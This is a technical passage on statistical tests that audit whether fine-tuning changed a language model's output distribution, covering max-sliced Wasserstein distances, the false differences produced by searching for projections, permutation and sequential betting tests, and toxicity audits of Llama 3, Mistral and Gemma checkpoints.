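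In *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances*, Nietert, Sadhu and colleagues (2022) analysed the direct search, which uses gradient ascent by sorting without a relaxation stage. The search comes near a point where the gradient is at most ε after a number of operations proportional to ε⁻⁴ n log n, so halving ε takes 16 times as many operations. This guarantee holds for W2 and for log-concave distributions, which include Gaussians, and its constant grows with the dimension. A point with a small gradient may also be a low peak, like the one at 0.54 in the three-dimensional example. Another algorithm in the paper finds the highest peak, but the number of directions it tries grows exponentially with the dimension.

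In experiments with 500 points, plain ascent was much faster than two more elaborate methods designed for projections onto subspaces. For encoder vectors, the practical choice is probably to run ascent from many starting directions, which could include the direction of a trained classifier, and keep the best result. RELAX provides a more principled start, but the computation it requires is hard to justify in 768 dimensions.

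### Projecting onto more than one line

A single direction can show only part of a change that has several components. An auditor can use several directions, as in the max-K-sliced distance that *Adjusted Wasserstein distances for bridging empirical and true distributions* (2026) considers, or project onto a k-dimensional subspace and compute the Wasserstein distance in it. The largest distance over all such subspaces never falls as k grows, because a larger subspace can contain the smaller one.

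Wang, Gao and Xie (2020), in *Two-sample Test using Projected Wasserstein Distance*, built a test on the subspace distance with W1. Larger subspaces make the test statistic noisier. The threshold that their theory requires shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2) when the subspace dimension k is 1 or 2, but only as n^(−1/k) for larger k. With 1,000 outputs per model, this factor is about 0.03 for two dimensions and 0.25 for five, so they recommend a small k. In their simulations with 30-dimensional data, the distance between samples from identical distributions also shrank more slowly with n when k was larger. The search takes more computation when k is above 1, because sorting no longer gives the matching and every step must solve or approximate a transport problem between two sets of n points. However, an auditor can plot a two-dimensional projection and inspect it.

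### Curved projections

Projecting onto straight lines captures some differences poorly, even when k is large. Suppose the baseline outputs lie on a small circle and the fine-tuned outputs on a larger one with the same centre. The two projected samples differ somewhat on every line but overlap heavily. Distance from the centre, which is not a linear score, separates the two sets of outputs almost completely.

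The kernel max-sliced distance searches among such nonlinear scores. Each candidate score is a weighted sum of a point's similarities to the observed outputs, as measured by a kernel, with a limit on the score's overall size. A dot-product kernel makes the scores linear and gives the ordinary max-sliced distance. With a Gaussian kernel, the scores can approximate any continuous function. In *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Kernel Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distances*, Wang, Boedihardjo and Xie (2024) tried the method on the two circles and found a score that closely resembled the distance from the centre.

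They also prove that computing the kernel distance exactly, for W2, is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP. They instead use a relaxation like that of RELAX, but over a 2n × 2n matrix, so the size of the problem depends on the number of outputs and not on the dimension. Their algorithm needs about n²δ⁻³ operations for an error of δ, while a standard solver needs about n^6.5. Some optimal solution has a rank of at most about √(2n), which is 44 for 1,000 outputs per model, although an actual score corresponds to rank one. The guarantee on the value is very weak, since it allows the squared true distance to be smaller than the relaxed value by a factor of about 7n⁴, but the method performed much better in practice.

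In tests on four kinds of data, the kernel distance had the highest power on three: a Gaussian against a mixture, and two image collections whose class proportions changed. The linear max-sliced distance had the highest power on the fourth, a change in the covariance of a Gaussian, where the best projection is already linear. Both methods had to search for a projection on one part of the data and test on another, while the sliced distance and several other competitors used all of it. An auditor who chooses the kernel version loses the list of feature weights, because the score is a sum over outputs.

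### A neural network on top of the projection

*Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (Hu and Lin, 2026) combines a learned subspace with a learned nonlinear score. It uses an equivalent of the coupling definition of W1, in which W1 is the largest difference in average score, E f(X) − E f(Y), over all functions f whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between those points. The function that attains this maximum is called the witness function, because it assigns higher scores where one distribution has more mass.

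Their test uses half of the data to search for the projection that maximises W1, with a penalty that encourages sparse weights, and then to train a neural network as the witness function on the projected points. It then compares the two samples' average scores on the other half and divides the difference by its standard error. Because the second half was not used to choose the score, the result follows a known Gaussian distribution in large samples, and the auditor needs no shuffles. Hu and Lin repeat the training for nine combinations of subspace dimension (1, 5 or 10) and penalty. They base the decision on the largest of the nine standardised results, using a threshold that accounts for selecting the largest.

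They compared the test with a three-dimensional projected Wasserstein test and a Gaussian kernel test, both calibrated by permutation. Each sample had 250 points. The table gives power first in 60 dimensions and then in 500, estimated over 500 repetitions at a nominal false positive rate of 5%.

| Kind of change | Hu and Lin's test | Projected Wasserstein test | Gaussian kernel test |
|---|---|---|---|
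| Means of a few coordinates | 91%, then 68% | 69%, then 14% | 91%, then 34% |
| Variances of a few coordinates | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 50% | 96%, then 7% |
| Shape of five coordinates, same mean and variance | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 12% | 100%, then 8% |
| Relations among 60 coordinates only | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 14% | 94%, then 5% |

The change stayed the same size as the dimension grew, so the tests lost power because of the added irrelevant coordinates. The projected Wasserstein test also searches for its directions, but without a sparsity penalty, and in 500 dimensions it lost most of its power in three of the four cases. This agrees with the gap between PDA and SPARDA in Mueller and Jaakkola's simulations and suggests that restricting the weights matters at least as much as searching for the direction.

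The changes in the first three rows are confined, or nearly confined, to a few coordinates, which favours a sparse method. There is no particular reason to expect a behaviour change to be sparse in the coordinates of a text encoder, so the method's advantage may be smaller there. Sparse changes are more plausible among named behaviour scores. The threshold relies on an approximation. In one simulation without any change, a version of the test that limits the number of nonzero weights reported a difference 7% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

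Splitting the data reduces power, and the p-value can change with the random split. Hu and Lin recommend combining the results of five to ten splits, which takes five to ten times as much training. A permutation test of PDA can use all the outputs for the search, but it has to repeat the search after every shuffle, because the search finds some separation even between samples from the same model.

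## How the search finds differences that are not there

A search for the direction that best separates two samples finds a large distance even when both come from the same model. Suppose an auditor collects two samples of n = 1,000 outputs each from one model, and the encoder turns the outputs into standard Gaussian vectors in d = 1,280 dimensions. The coordinates along every line then have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for both samples, and the true distance is zero.

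On a line that the auditor fixes in advance, the two sample means almost agree. Each mean has variance 1/n, so with n = 1,000 the gap between them has a standard error of √(2/1,000) = 0.045. A search, however, can find a line that combines the chance gaps in all d = 1,280 coordinates. Let D be the vector from one sample mean to the other. Its coordinates are independent, each with variance 2/n, so its squared length is about 2d/n = 2.56 and its length about 1.6. Projecting onto the direction of D preserves this length, so the largest mean gap a search can find is about 1.6 standard deviations, or 36 times the standard error for a fixed line.

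W1 and W2 are never smaller than the gap between the means, so the max-sliced distance is at least 1.6 too. A plot of the projected outputs would show two bell curves with their centres 1.6 apart, and a cut-off halfway between them would classify 79% of the outputs correctly.

### Perfect separation of random labels

Some other line separates the two samples without a single error. James Wendel and Thomas Cover worked out in the 1960s how often this happens by chance. Take N points in general position, meaning that no d of them lie on a common hyperplane through the origin, and label each one by tossing a fair coin. Let C(N, d) be the number of labellings that some hyperplane through the origin separates. When one more point arrives, every separable labelling of the old points extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point. Forcing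 the hyperplane through that point uses up one dimension, so C(N, d − 1) labellings extend in both ways, and

C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

Pascal's triangle follows the same recurrence. Solving this recurrence shows that the probability that random labels are separable equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

The auditor has 2,000 pooled outputs. In 1,999 tosses the average number of heads is about 1,000 and the standard deviation is 22, so 1,280 heads would be more than 12 standard deviations above average. The chance that no hyperplane separates the samples is below 10⁻³⁰. (The auditor's labels are 1,000 of each kind rather than coin tosses, but a Gaussian vector and its mirror image have the same distribution, so the probability is the same.)

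When N = 2d the probability is exactly one half, and in high dimensions it drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 close to that point as N grows. So random labels are almost always separable when there are clearly fewer points than twice the number of dimensions, which here means fewer than about 1,280 outputs per model. The mouse study by Mueller and Jaakkola was far inside this range, with 3,005 cells and 10,305 genes, so an unrestricted direction could have separated any relabelling of those cells. SPARDA's penalty on the weights restricts the search, but the better evidence for its top genes is their agreement with published biology.

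### How many outputs shrink the false distance

Mueller and Jaakkola prove a guarantee for PDA when both samples come from one distribution with a density on a ball of radius R. The largest squared W2 along any line is below ε with probability at least

1 − C₁ (1 + R²/ε)^d exp(−C₂ n ε²/R⁴)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The exponential limits the chance of a false distance above ε along one fixed line. A search covers infinitely many lines, but neighbouring lines give nearly the same distance, so it is enough to control a fine grid of them. In d dimensions the grid needs about (1 + R²/ε)^d lines, and the chance that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of the separate chances. Taking logarithms, the total stays below δ if

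n ≥ (R⁴/(C₂ε²)) · [ d log(1 + R²/ε) + log(C₁/δ) ]

The guaranteed sample size therefore grows in proportion to d.

Their guarantee for a real difference has no such factor. If the squared W2 is at least Δ along some line, the maximum over all lines exceeds Δ − ε with probability at least 1 − 4 exp(−nε²/(16R⁴)) in any dimension, because the sample estimate only has to be accurate along that one line. Extra dimensions leave a real difference the same size but raise the level that noise reaches, until the real difference no longer stands out. Mueller and Jaakkola leave open what SPARDA can guarantee when d grows in proportion to n, which is roughly the auditor's situation.

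Boedihardjo's bounds for the max-sliced W1 seem at first to contradict this. If no vector is longer than r, the expected distance between a sample and its own distribution is at most a constant times r/√n, and the constant does not depend on d. Earlier bounds had been proportional to rd/√n and then r√d/√n, or had avoided the dimension at the price of a slower rate, n^(−1/3). He also proves that the expected distance for centred data is at least

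E‖X‖ / (2√(2n))

so nobody can improve the upper bound by more than a constant factor in general.

The dimension still matters because it affects the length of the vectors. Standard Gaussian vectors in 1,280 dimensions are about 35.8 long, and the lower bound gives 0.40 for a sample of 1,000. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 would divide the false distance by 35.8, but it would also shrink the spread of the outputs along a typical line, and any real shift, by the same factor. Relative to that spread, the false distance is of order √(d/n) with or without rescaling.

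The max-sliced W2 can shrink even more slowly. Boedihardjo's worst case has only two possible outputs, at opposite points a distance 2r apart, each with probability 1/2. If the share of the first output differs by 0.02 between two samples, an ordinary fluctuation with 1,000 outputs each, then 2% of the mass has to move a distance of 2r, so W1 = 0.04r but W2 = 2r√0.02 ≈ 0.28r. In this case W2 falls only as n^(−1/4). Outputs that divide sharply into refusals and answers would behave similarly.

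He also uses the distribution from Meckes's example, which has 2d equally likely points on the coordinate axes at distance √d from the origin. When d = 1,280, the axis with the most points in a sample of 1,000 typically has about five. The sample's mean square along that axis is then 5 × 1,280/1,000 = 6.4, while the distribution's is 1. The W2 distance along that axis between the sample and the distribution it came from is therefore at least √6.4 − 1 = 1.5.

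### What a search can make of pure noise

Statisticians have studied the same danger in projection pursuit, which looks for projections of a single sample that seem interesting, usually because they are far from Gaussian. Pires and Branco (2019) prove in *High dimensionality* that if the number of dimensions is at least the number of points minus one, then for any two-dimensional arrangement of that many points, some projection of the data reproduces it, up to stretching and shearing. In 1,280 dimensions, this applies to up to 1,281 pooled outputs, or 640 from each model. It happens because standardising such data to remove correlations leaves every point equally far from every other, whatever the original data were.

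Pires and Branco illustrate this by projecting 400 photographs of faces, each with 10,304 pixels, so that the resulting points form an arbitrary picture. Their second dataset measures 2,000 genes in 62 samples of colon tissue, 22 normal and 40 from tumours. Even after reducing the data to ten randomly chosen genes, they could find a projection that visibly separated the two groups. Some of that separation may be real, since tumours differ from normal tissue, but the example suggests that a search can find false differences even when there are far fewer dimensions than points.

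As Radojicic, Nordhausen and Virta (2021) point out in *Kurtosis-Based Projection Pursuit for Matrix-Valued Data*, a search can find projections that look non-Gaussian even though Diaconis and Freedman found that most projections look Gaussian. Such projections are very rare, so random directions almost never produce them, but a search is designed to find them.

For large samples, the shapes that projections can take depend on the ratio of dimensions to points. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied Gaussian data with no structure. If the ratio tends to zero, every projection looks Gaussian. If it tends to infinity, we can find a projection that approximates any given distribution. At a fixed ratio between these extremes, only some non-Gaussian shapes are possible. The auditor's pooled data have a ratio of 1,280/2,000 = 0.64, so they fall in this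 middle case. Bickel and colleagues also show that projections using only a few of the variables all look Gaussian in the limit, which is a reason to use sparse directions.

Zhou and Montanari (2022), in *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit*, study the middle case and give an upper bound on the W2 distance between the projections and a Gaussian. They show that the bound is tight by calculating how the points are distributed along the direction chosen by a maximum-margin classifier. A standard classifier trained on meaningless labels therefore finds about as much false structure as any projection of pure noise can show.

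A projection may exist but be too hard to find. In *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) determine exactly which projections of Gaussian noise a large class of algorithms can find. The output of these algorithms changes at most in proportion to a change in the data, by a factor that does not grow with the dimension. The class includes many gradient-based methods.

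Their answer describes each projected point as the end of a random path that starts at 0 and runs for one unit of time. With no search, the path is ordinary Brownian motion, with volatility 1, and ends at a standard normal value. A search amounts to steering the paths within a budget. In the simplest version, which ignores the signs of the projected values, the search can vary the volatility σ as the path unfolds, provided that at every moment

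E[(σ − 1)²] ≤ d/N

where N is the number of points. The algorithms can reach the distributions that such paths produce, together with their limits, and no others. With a ratio of 0.64, σ can be 1.8 throughout. This gives a projection with a standard deviation of 1.8, in data whose true standard deviation is 1 in every direction. If N is much larger than d, the budget vanishes and only the Gaussian is left.

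Huang and colleagues study a single unlabelled sample rather than a comparison of two, and their theorem holds in the limit of large N and d. It still matters in practice because the false distance a search returns depends on the algorithm as well as the data. A threshold derived for the true maximum could be too high for an algorithm that doesn't reach that maximum, which would reduce the test's power.

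### Repeating the whole search after every shuffle

An auditor can account for the false distance by repeating the search after every shuffle of a permutation test. With no real change, the original search finds a mean gap of about 1.6, but so does the search after each shuffle, and the original gap therefore does not rank unusually high. As *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) notes, the Wasserstein distance between samples from one distribution depends on that distribution, but a permutation test is exact regardless. It stays exact even if the search misses the true maximum, as long as the same search procedure is used for every labelling.

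The shortcut of searching once and then shuffling the labels along the direction found makes the test invalid. Along the direction of D, the two halves of the pooled data are centred 0.8 on either side of the pooled mean, so the pooled variance is 1 + 0.8² = 1.64. With the direction fixed, the mean gap after a shuffle has a standard deviation of √(1.64 × 2/1,000) = 0.057. The original gap of 1.6 is 28 times as large, so the test gives a false positive practically every time.

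Milder shortcuts can cause the same bias. The original labelling has an advantage if the auditor picks the sparsity penalty on the original data and keeps it for the shuffles, or gives the original search more starting points. For each shuffle, the auditor has to rerun every step that used the labels.

The main drawback is computing time. Each step of gradient ascent on these samples takes roughly ten million operations. If every search takes 100 steps from each of ten starting directions, the original search and the 199 searches on shuffled data need about two trillion operations in total, which is manageable on a graphics card.

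Theoretical thresholds would avoid the repetition but are usually useless at realistic sample sizes. Wang and colleagues derived one for their projected Wasserstein test, found it conservative and used 100 permutations in their experiments instead. For projections onto single lines, with vectors of length at most 1 and 1,000 outputs per model, their formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 at the 5% level. Two such vectors are at most 2 apart, so the test could never report a change.

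### Known, averaged and searched directions

Calibration removes the false alarms, but the test may still lack the power to detect a real change. Suppose fine-tuning moves every output by 0.5 along one direction v and changes nothing else.

If the auditor knew v beforehand, the mean gap along it would be 0.5 on average, with a standard error of 0.045. A gap of about 11 standard errors would be easy to detect.

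If v is unknown, the auditor can use the squared length of D, which is the largest squared mean gap along any line. With no change it averages 2.56, as before. It is then 2/n times the sum of the squares of d standard normal variables. Each square has variance 2, so the standard deviation of the squared length is (2/n)√(2d) = 0.101. The shift adds 0.5² = 0.25 on average, which is 2.5 standard deviations. A permutation test would detect the shift a little less than 80% of the time.

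Averaging the squared mean gap over all directions gives the same test as searching for its maximum. The squared gap along θ is (θ·D)². Its maximum over θ is ‖D‖² and its average is ‖D‖²/d, so the maximum is d times the average for every labelling. Both statistics therefore rank the permutations identically and produce the same p-value. When only the means differ, a full search has no more power than the average, even though the distance it gives is 36 times as large (before squaring).

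A search over directions can detect some changes of shape that a comparison of total variance would miss. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the means alone and raises the variance along one direction from 1 to 4. The total variance over all directions rises from 1,280 to 1,283, which is only 1.3 standard errors, because the difference between the two samples' total variances has a standard error of 2.26. If we instead search for the direction in which the fine-tuned outputs vary most, a standard result on random matrices predicts a largest variance of about 5.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. For pure noise, the largest variance is about 4.5 and fluctuates by only a few hundredths. But the same theory gives a sharp threshold of 1 + √(d/n) = 2.13 for the true variance along the direction, below which the largest variance found stays at the noise level.

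A result can be significant even when the search has found the wrong direction. With the shift of 0.5, the squared length of D is about 2.56 + 0.25 = 2.81, of which only 0.25 comes from the change. The cosine of the angle between D and v is about 0.5/√2.81 = 0.30, so the angle is about 73 degrees. An auditor who read the outputs at the two ends of the line along D, or interpreted D's largest weights, would mostly be interpreting noise. Raising the cosine to 0.9 would take about 44,000 outputs from each model.

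### Searching on one half and testing on the other

Splitting the data avoids the repeated searches. The auditor uses half of the outputs to choose a direction and measures the distance along it on the other half. Because the choice did not depend on the second half, the direction counts as fixed in advance, and an ordinary permutation test along it is exact.

Splitting costs power twice, because the search has fewer outputs to find the direction and the test has fewer to detect the shift. With m = 500 outputs per model in each half, the calculation goes as follows:

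1. In the search half, noise contributes 2d/m = 5.12 to the squared length of the mean gap, and the shift contributes 0.25. The length is √5.37 = 2.32.
2. The cosine between the direction found and v is about 0.5/2.32 = 0.22.
3. In the test half, the direction therefore preserves 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.108 of the shift.
4. The standard error there is √(2/500) = 0.063, so the change stands at 0.108/0.063 = 1.7 standard errors.

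The auditor sees a gap of 2.32 in the half of the data used for the search, but an average gap of 0.11 in the other half. The test would detect the change only about half the time. When noise dominates the search, as it does here, splitting the data divides the number of standard errors by about √2 compared with the permutation test on all the data, so the auditor needs roughly 40% more outputs to compensate.

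More data helps all the methods. With 5,000 outputs per model, each half has 2,500. Noise then contributes only 1.02 in the first step, and the cosine rises to 0.44. The shift along the direction is 0.22, which is 7.8 times the standard error of 0.028.

| Method | 1,000 outputs per model | 5,000 outputs per model |
|---|---|---|
| Direction known beforehand | 11.2 | 25 |
| Squared mean gap on all the data, averaged or maximised | 2.5 | 12.4 |
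| Direction searched on one half, tested on the other | 1.7 | 7.8 |

The table gives the size of the change, measured in standard errors. Knowing the direction helps far more than choosing between averaging and searching, at least for this kind of change.

Testing on a held-out half of the data can expose a bad direction, but it doesn't help the search find a good one. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026) demonstrate this in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*. They searched unlabelled data for the direction with the lowest excess kurtosis, a measure of shape that is 0 for a Gaussian and reaches its minimum of −2 when half the points fall on one spot and half on another. A low value can indicate two hidden groups. But if an even number n of points has at least n − 1 dimensions of pure Gaussian noise, some direction within the noise reaches exactly −2. False minima appear even with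 fewer noise dimensions.

When Grozavescu and Girolami added noise coordinates to data with two real groups, an unrestricted search found directions nearly perpendicular to the true one. With 800 held-out points, a false direction could still look better than the true one by chance. With 12,800, the true direction looked better, but the search had never found it. Doubling the number of points barely changed the direction the search found. Their search had no labels, whereas an auditor's does, so the failure may be less severe in an audit. By contrast, the direction of the mean gap improves steadily with more data, as the step from 1,000 to 5,000 outputs shows.

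### Sparse directions and the bootstrap

Limiting the number of nonzero weights leaves the search fewer ways to fit noise. For example, the direction might be allowed to use only ten of the 1,280 coordinates. Measured in standard errors, each coordinate's chance gap follows a standard normal distribution, and the ten values largest in magnitude out of 1,280 have squares that average about 8.9. The squared standard error is 2/1,000, so the largest squared gap the search can find is about 10 × 8.9 × 2/1,000 = 0.18. The largest gap is therefore about 0.42, compared with 1.6 when the direction can use every coordinate.

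If fine-tuning shifts a single behaviour score by 0.5, that score is 11 standard errors from zero, while the largest of 1,280 chance gaps is usually about 3.5 standard errors, so the auditor would find the shift easily. But if the shift has a random direction in an encoder's space, the best ten coordinates preserve only 26% of it, or 0.13, which is well below the 0.42 that noise produces.

Sparse searches still need calibration, and the bootstrap is an alternative to shuffling. Hu and Lin (2025), in *Two-sample distribution tests in high dimensions via max-sliced Wasserstein distance and bootstrapping*, base a bootstrap on the same formula for W1 as their neural test. Under this formula, the max-sliced W1 is the largest difference in average score over all lines and all permitted scores on each line. Hu and Lin use existing statistical tools for the maximum of many averages to approximate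 the distribution of the max-sliced W1 when nothing has changed.

Unlike shuffling, the bootstrap gives confidence intervals that hold simultaneously for the max-sliced distances of several chosen projections. An auditor with 50 behaviour scores could use them to learn which scores have changed, without running separate tests and correcting for the number of tests. But the bootstrap guarantees its false positive rate only in large samples, and it takes a lot of computation. In their later paper on neural tests, Hu and Lin themselves criticise the method for the computation it needs and for its relatively low power, which they attribute to its use of one-dimensional projections.

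### A subspace fixed in advance

Restricting the search to a subspace of k dimensions reduces the noise for the same reason, and it doesn't require the change to be sparse. The standard deviation of the noise in the squared mean gap falls from (2/n)√(2d) to (2/n)√(2k). With k = 20 and n = 1,000, a shift of 0.5 that lies wholly within the subspace comes to 19.8 standard errors, compared with 2.5 in the full space. With a half split it still comes to 6.9. Random labels are also no longer separable, because 2,000 points is far more than twice the 20 dimensions.

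The difficulty is choosing a subspace that contains the change. If it preserves a share f of the squared shift, the number of standard errors is f times what it would be for a complete capture. The restriction therefore pays off when

f > √(k/d)

For a 20-dimensional subspace of 1,280 dimensions, f, the fraction of the squared shift that the subspace preserves, has to exceed 12.5%, which is about 35% of the shift's length. This is a modest requirement for an auditor with some idea of what to look for, but a randomly chosen subspace fails it because it preserves only 20/1,280 = 1.6% of the squared shift on average.

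Instead of using named behaviour scores, one can fix the subspace by taking the main principal components of the pooled outputs, ignoring which model produced each output. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the pooled outputs, so the subspace stays the same and the permutation test remains exact. But the components capture the directions in which outputs vary most, such as topic and length, and a safety-relevant change may lie in other directions.

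Grozavescu and Girolami measured how strong a signal has to be for principal components to capture its direction, and how strong it has to be for a kurtosis search to find it within the correct subspace. With 4,096 points in 1,024 dimensions, principal components needed a signal strength of 2.20 and the kurtosis search needed 0.92. In 32 dimensions, they needed 0.68 and 0.91. Finding the subspace was thus the harder task in high dimensions, where knowing it in advance would help most. They warn that the point at which the two tasks become equally hard depends on the success criterion and on what else varies in the data. That point moved by two orders of magnitude in one configuration, where a direction unrelated to the groups no longer had the greatest variance.

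The size of the subspace mattered more than their theory had suggested. They expected the smallest signal that the kurtosis search could find to grow as the 1/8 power of the number of dimensions searched, but they measured an exponent of 0.325. Going from 2 dimensions to 32 therefore made the required signal about 2.5 times as strong, not the 1.4 times they expected.

An auditor can also use known structure in the data to restrict the weights. Radojicic and colleagues do this for data that come as tables, such as images, by giving one weight to each row and one to each column. For a brain scan of 64 by 64 pixels, this reduces the number of free parameters from 4,095 to 126. An auditor who takes a 1,280-dimensional vector from each of 20 layers of an encoder could do the same, with one weight per layer and one per coordinate. The search would then have 1,298 free parameters instead of 25,599,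 though it would miss a change whose direction differs from layer to layer.

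## Detecting behaviour change with scored outputs

An auditor who knows which behaviour to worry about does not have to search for a direction. A behaviour score, such as the output of a toxicity classifier, turns each text into one number, so the two samples can be compared in one dimension. In the earlier Gaussian example with 1,000 outputs per model, the shift stood out more than four times as clearly with a known direction as with a search. A good behaviour score gives the auditor the same advantage, but the auditor will miss changes that do not affect it.

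Once the outputs have scores, the auditor can sort the scores to get W1 and shuffle the labels to get a p-value. This test requires a sample size fixed in advance, which is hard to choose because the number of samples needed depends on how large the change is, and that is unknown. Running an ordinary 5% test after every batch and stopping at the first rejection raises the false positive rate, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. When comparing the means of two normal distributions, ten evenly spaced tests raise the rate from 5% to about 19%. Richter and colleagues designed their auditing test to avoid this problem.

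### Betting on the scores

The test is a series of bets against the null hypothesis that the two models have the same distribution of scores. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and gives each prompt to both models. If the baseline model's answer scores b and the fine-tuned model's answer scores b′, the auditor multiplies the wealth by

1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)

Here φ is a small neural network that turns a score into a number between −q and q, where q is less than 1/2, so the factor is always positive. The network should give high values to scores typical of the baseline model and low values to scores typical of the fine-tuned one. After each batch, the auditor retrains φ on all the scores so far to maximise the average logarithm of the factor, then uses the result to bet on the next batch. The auditor reports a change when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false positive rate, so the threshold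 is 20 for a rate of 5%.

Suppose the score is 1 for a toxic answer and 0 otherwise, and the network currently gives φ(0) = 0.2 and φ(1) = −0.2. When only the fine-tuned model's answer is toxic, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.4. When only the baseline model's answer is toxic, it shrinks by a factor of 0.6, and when the two scores agree, it stays the same. If the third disagreement goes against the auditor and all the others go the auditor's way, the run looks like this:

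| Disagreement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 1.40 | 1.96 | 1.18 | 1.65 | 3.23 | 6.32 | 12.4 | 17.4 | 24.3 |

The auditor stops at the twelfth disagreement. With these bets, if 10% of the baseline model's answers and 30% of the fine-tuned model's are toxic, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 54 prompts.

The test is anytime-valid, meaning that its result is valid however often the auditor looks. If both models have the same distribution of scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the factor averages 1. This is true for any φ, provided the auditor trained it only on earlier batches. The wealth is then like a gambler's money in a fair game, and no rule for when to stop can raise its average above 1. The wealth therefore reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. If it did so more often, an auditor who stopped at that point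 would have an average final wealth above 0.05 × 20 = 1. This bound is called Ville's inequality, after a 1939 work by Jean Ville.

The network receives the scores without the prompts, so changes on different prompts can cancel out and go undetected, as they can when answers are pooled without their prompts.

Richter and colleagues also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves, after every batch of 25 prompts. They compared each of three models with itself, using up to 4,000 prompts and 24 runs per model. The repeated test gave two false alarms for each of two models and none for the third, while the betting test gave one in total. These counts are too small to show much, and the mathematics is a better reason to expect repeated testing to raise too many false alarms.

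### Ignoring small changes

Fine-tuning nearly always changes the scores a little, and an auditor may want to ignore changes up to some tolerance ε. The null hypothesis is then that the distance between the two score distributions is at most ε. To test it, the auditor divides every factor by exp(ε). Richter and colleagues define a distance to fit this rule, the neural net distance:

D = max over φ of E φ(b) − E φ(b′)

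where the maximum is over all the networks that the test could use. If D is at most ε, the average factor is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which is never above 1, so Ville's inequality still applies.

Like Hu and Lin's neural test, W1 has the same form as the neural net distance D, but it limits the function's slope to 1 instead of limiting its height. The two distances can therefore differ sharply. If the baseline model always scored 0.50 and the fine-tuned model always scored 0.51, W1 would be 0.01. A steep enough network could output q for the first score and −q for the second, so D could reach 2q, its largest possible value. An auditor who cares about the size of a change in toxicity would find W1 easier to interpret, because it measures how far the scores have moved, while D measures how easily a network can tell them apart.

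A tolerance value means little by itself, so Richter and colleagues set ε by measuring the distance that a harmless change produces. For toxicity, they compared Llama 3 with itself under different sampling settings. They raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 and the maximum length from 100 to 250 tokens, and lowered top-p from 0.9 to 0.7, which gave an estimated distance of 0.0038. For translation, they used the distance between the same model's scores with a simple prompt and with a prompt containing worked examples. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) applies a similar idea to the null hypothesis, widening it to cover rewordings of a query that preserve its meaning.

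The estimates fall short of the true distance, because the true distance is a maximum over all networks and each estimate comes from a network trained on limited data. For two of the fine-tuned checkpoints that Richter and colleagues examined, the estimate kept rising until they had used their whole set of prompts. They therefore compromise by averaging a network's estimates after one batch and after nearly all the batches in a test. The false positive guarantee applies to the number ε, but it may not cover the harmless change that the auditor used to choose ε, because the true distance for that change may be larger than ε.

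The tolerance also reduces power more than Richter and colleagues' proof suggests. They argue that an ideal network would eventually detect any distance above ε. But wealth compounds, so its growth depends on the average logarithm of the factors, which is smaller than the average gain. Suppose 40% of the baseline model's answers and 50% of the fine-tuned model's are toxic, and q = 0.4. The neural net distance is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Suppose also that only the fine-tuned model's answer is toxic on 30% of prompts, and only the baseline model's on 20%. The best possible bet multiplies the wealth by 1.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.3 log 1.2 + 0.2 log 0.8 = 0.010 per prompt. With a tolerance of 0.05, the auditor subtracts 0.05 per prompt, and the wealth shrinks towards zero even though the distance is above the tolerance.

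In practice the mismatch is smaller, because the networks used to estimate the distances also maximise the average logarithm. In this example, the best bet has an average gain of 0.02, so an auditor would report a distance of about 0.02 instead of 0.08. For small changes, the average gain is about twice the growth rate. A fine-tuned model's estimated distance therefore has to be roughly twice the tolerance before the test can be expected to detect the change. This does not affect the false positive guarantee.

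### Toxicity after fine-tuning

Richter and colleagues tested Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Gemma-1.1-7b-it, three open models from 2023 and 2024. They removed the models' safety training by fine-tuning each model on 50,000 instructions with unsafe answers, and saved ten checkpoints along the way. The models then continued prompts from the standard dataset RealToxicityPrompts, and the Perspective API classifier scored the results. A score can be read as the share of readers who would find the text toxic.

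With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the baseline model in almost 80% of 48 runs. The test needed fewer prompts for checkpoints further away, as measured by the Wasserstein distance between the toxicity scores. When Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds and up to 4,000 prompts, false positives stayed below 5%, which means at most one false alarm in the 24 runs per model. More convincingly, they also compared each of the ten Llama 3 checkpoints with itself 24 times and got two false alarms in 240 runs, both at the same checkpoint.

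Training on thousands of unsafe answers is a drastic change, and the developer would know about it. A second study is closer to the problem of unintended change. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five mixes of ordinary tasks from the public collection Super-NaturalInstructions. One mix, for example, combined program execution, part-of-speech tagging and mathematics. For reference, they included an "uncensored" Llama 3 variant, trained to refuse less, which someone might well expect to be the worst.

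Average toxicity rose after instruction-tuning, and the Wasserstein and neural net distances from the original model rose with it. The model trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and handling altered sentences was the most toxic, more so than the uncensored one. The stereotype examples may be the reason, since such a dataset has to contain offensive statements, but Richter and colleagues did not test each task separately. They also trained only one model per mix, so another training run could change the toxicity ranking.

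They then varied the tolerance from 0.0038, the distance for changed sampling settings, to 0.076, the distance for the uncensored model. They ran each test 24 times, using up to 4,000 prompts per run. At the low end, the test detected all five instruction-tuned models every time. It detected a model less often as the tolerance approached that model's estimated distance, which fits the calculation above. Even with the smallest tolerance, the auditor has divided the wealth by exp(15.2), or about four million, after 4,000 prompts.

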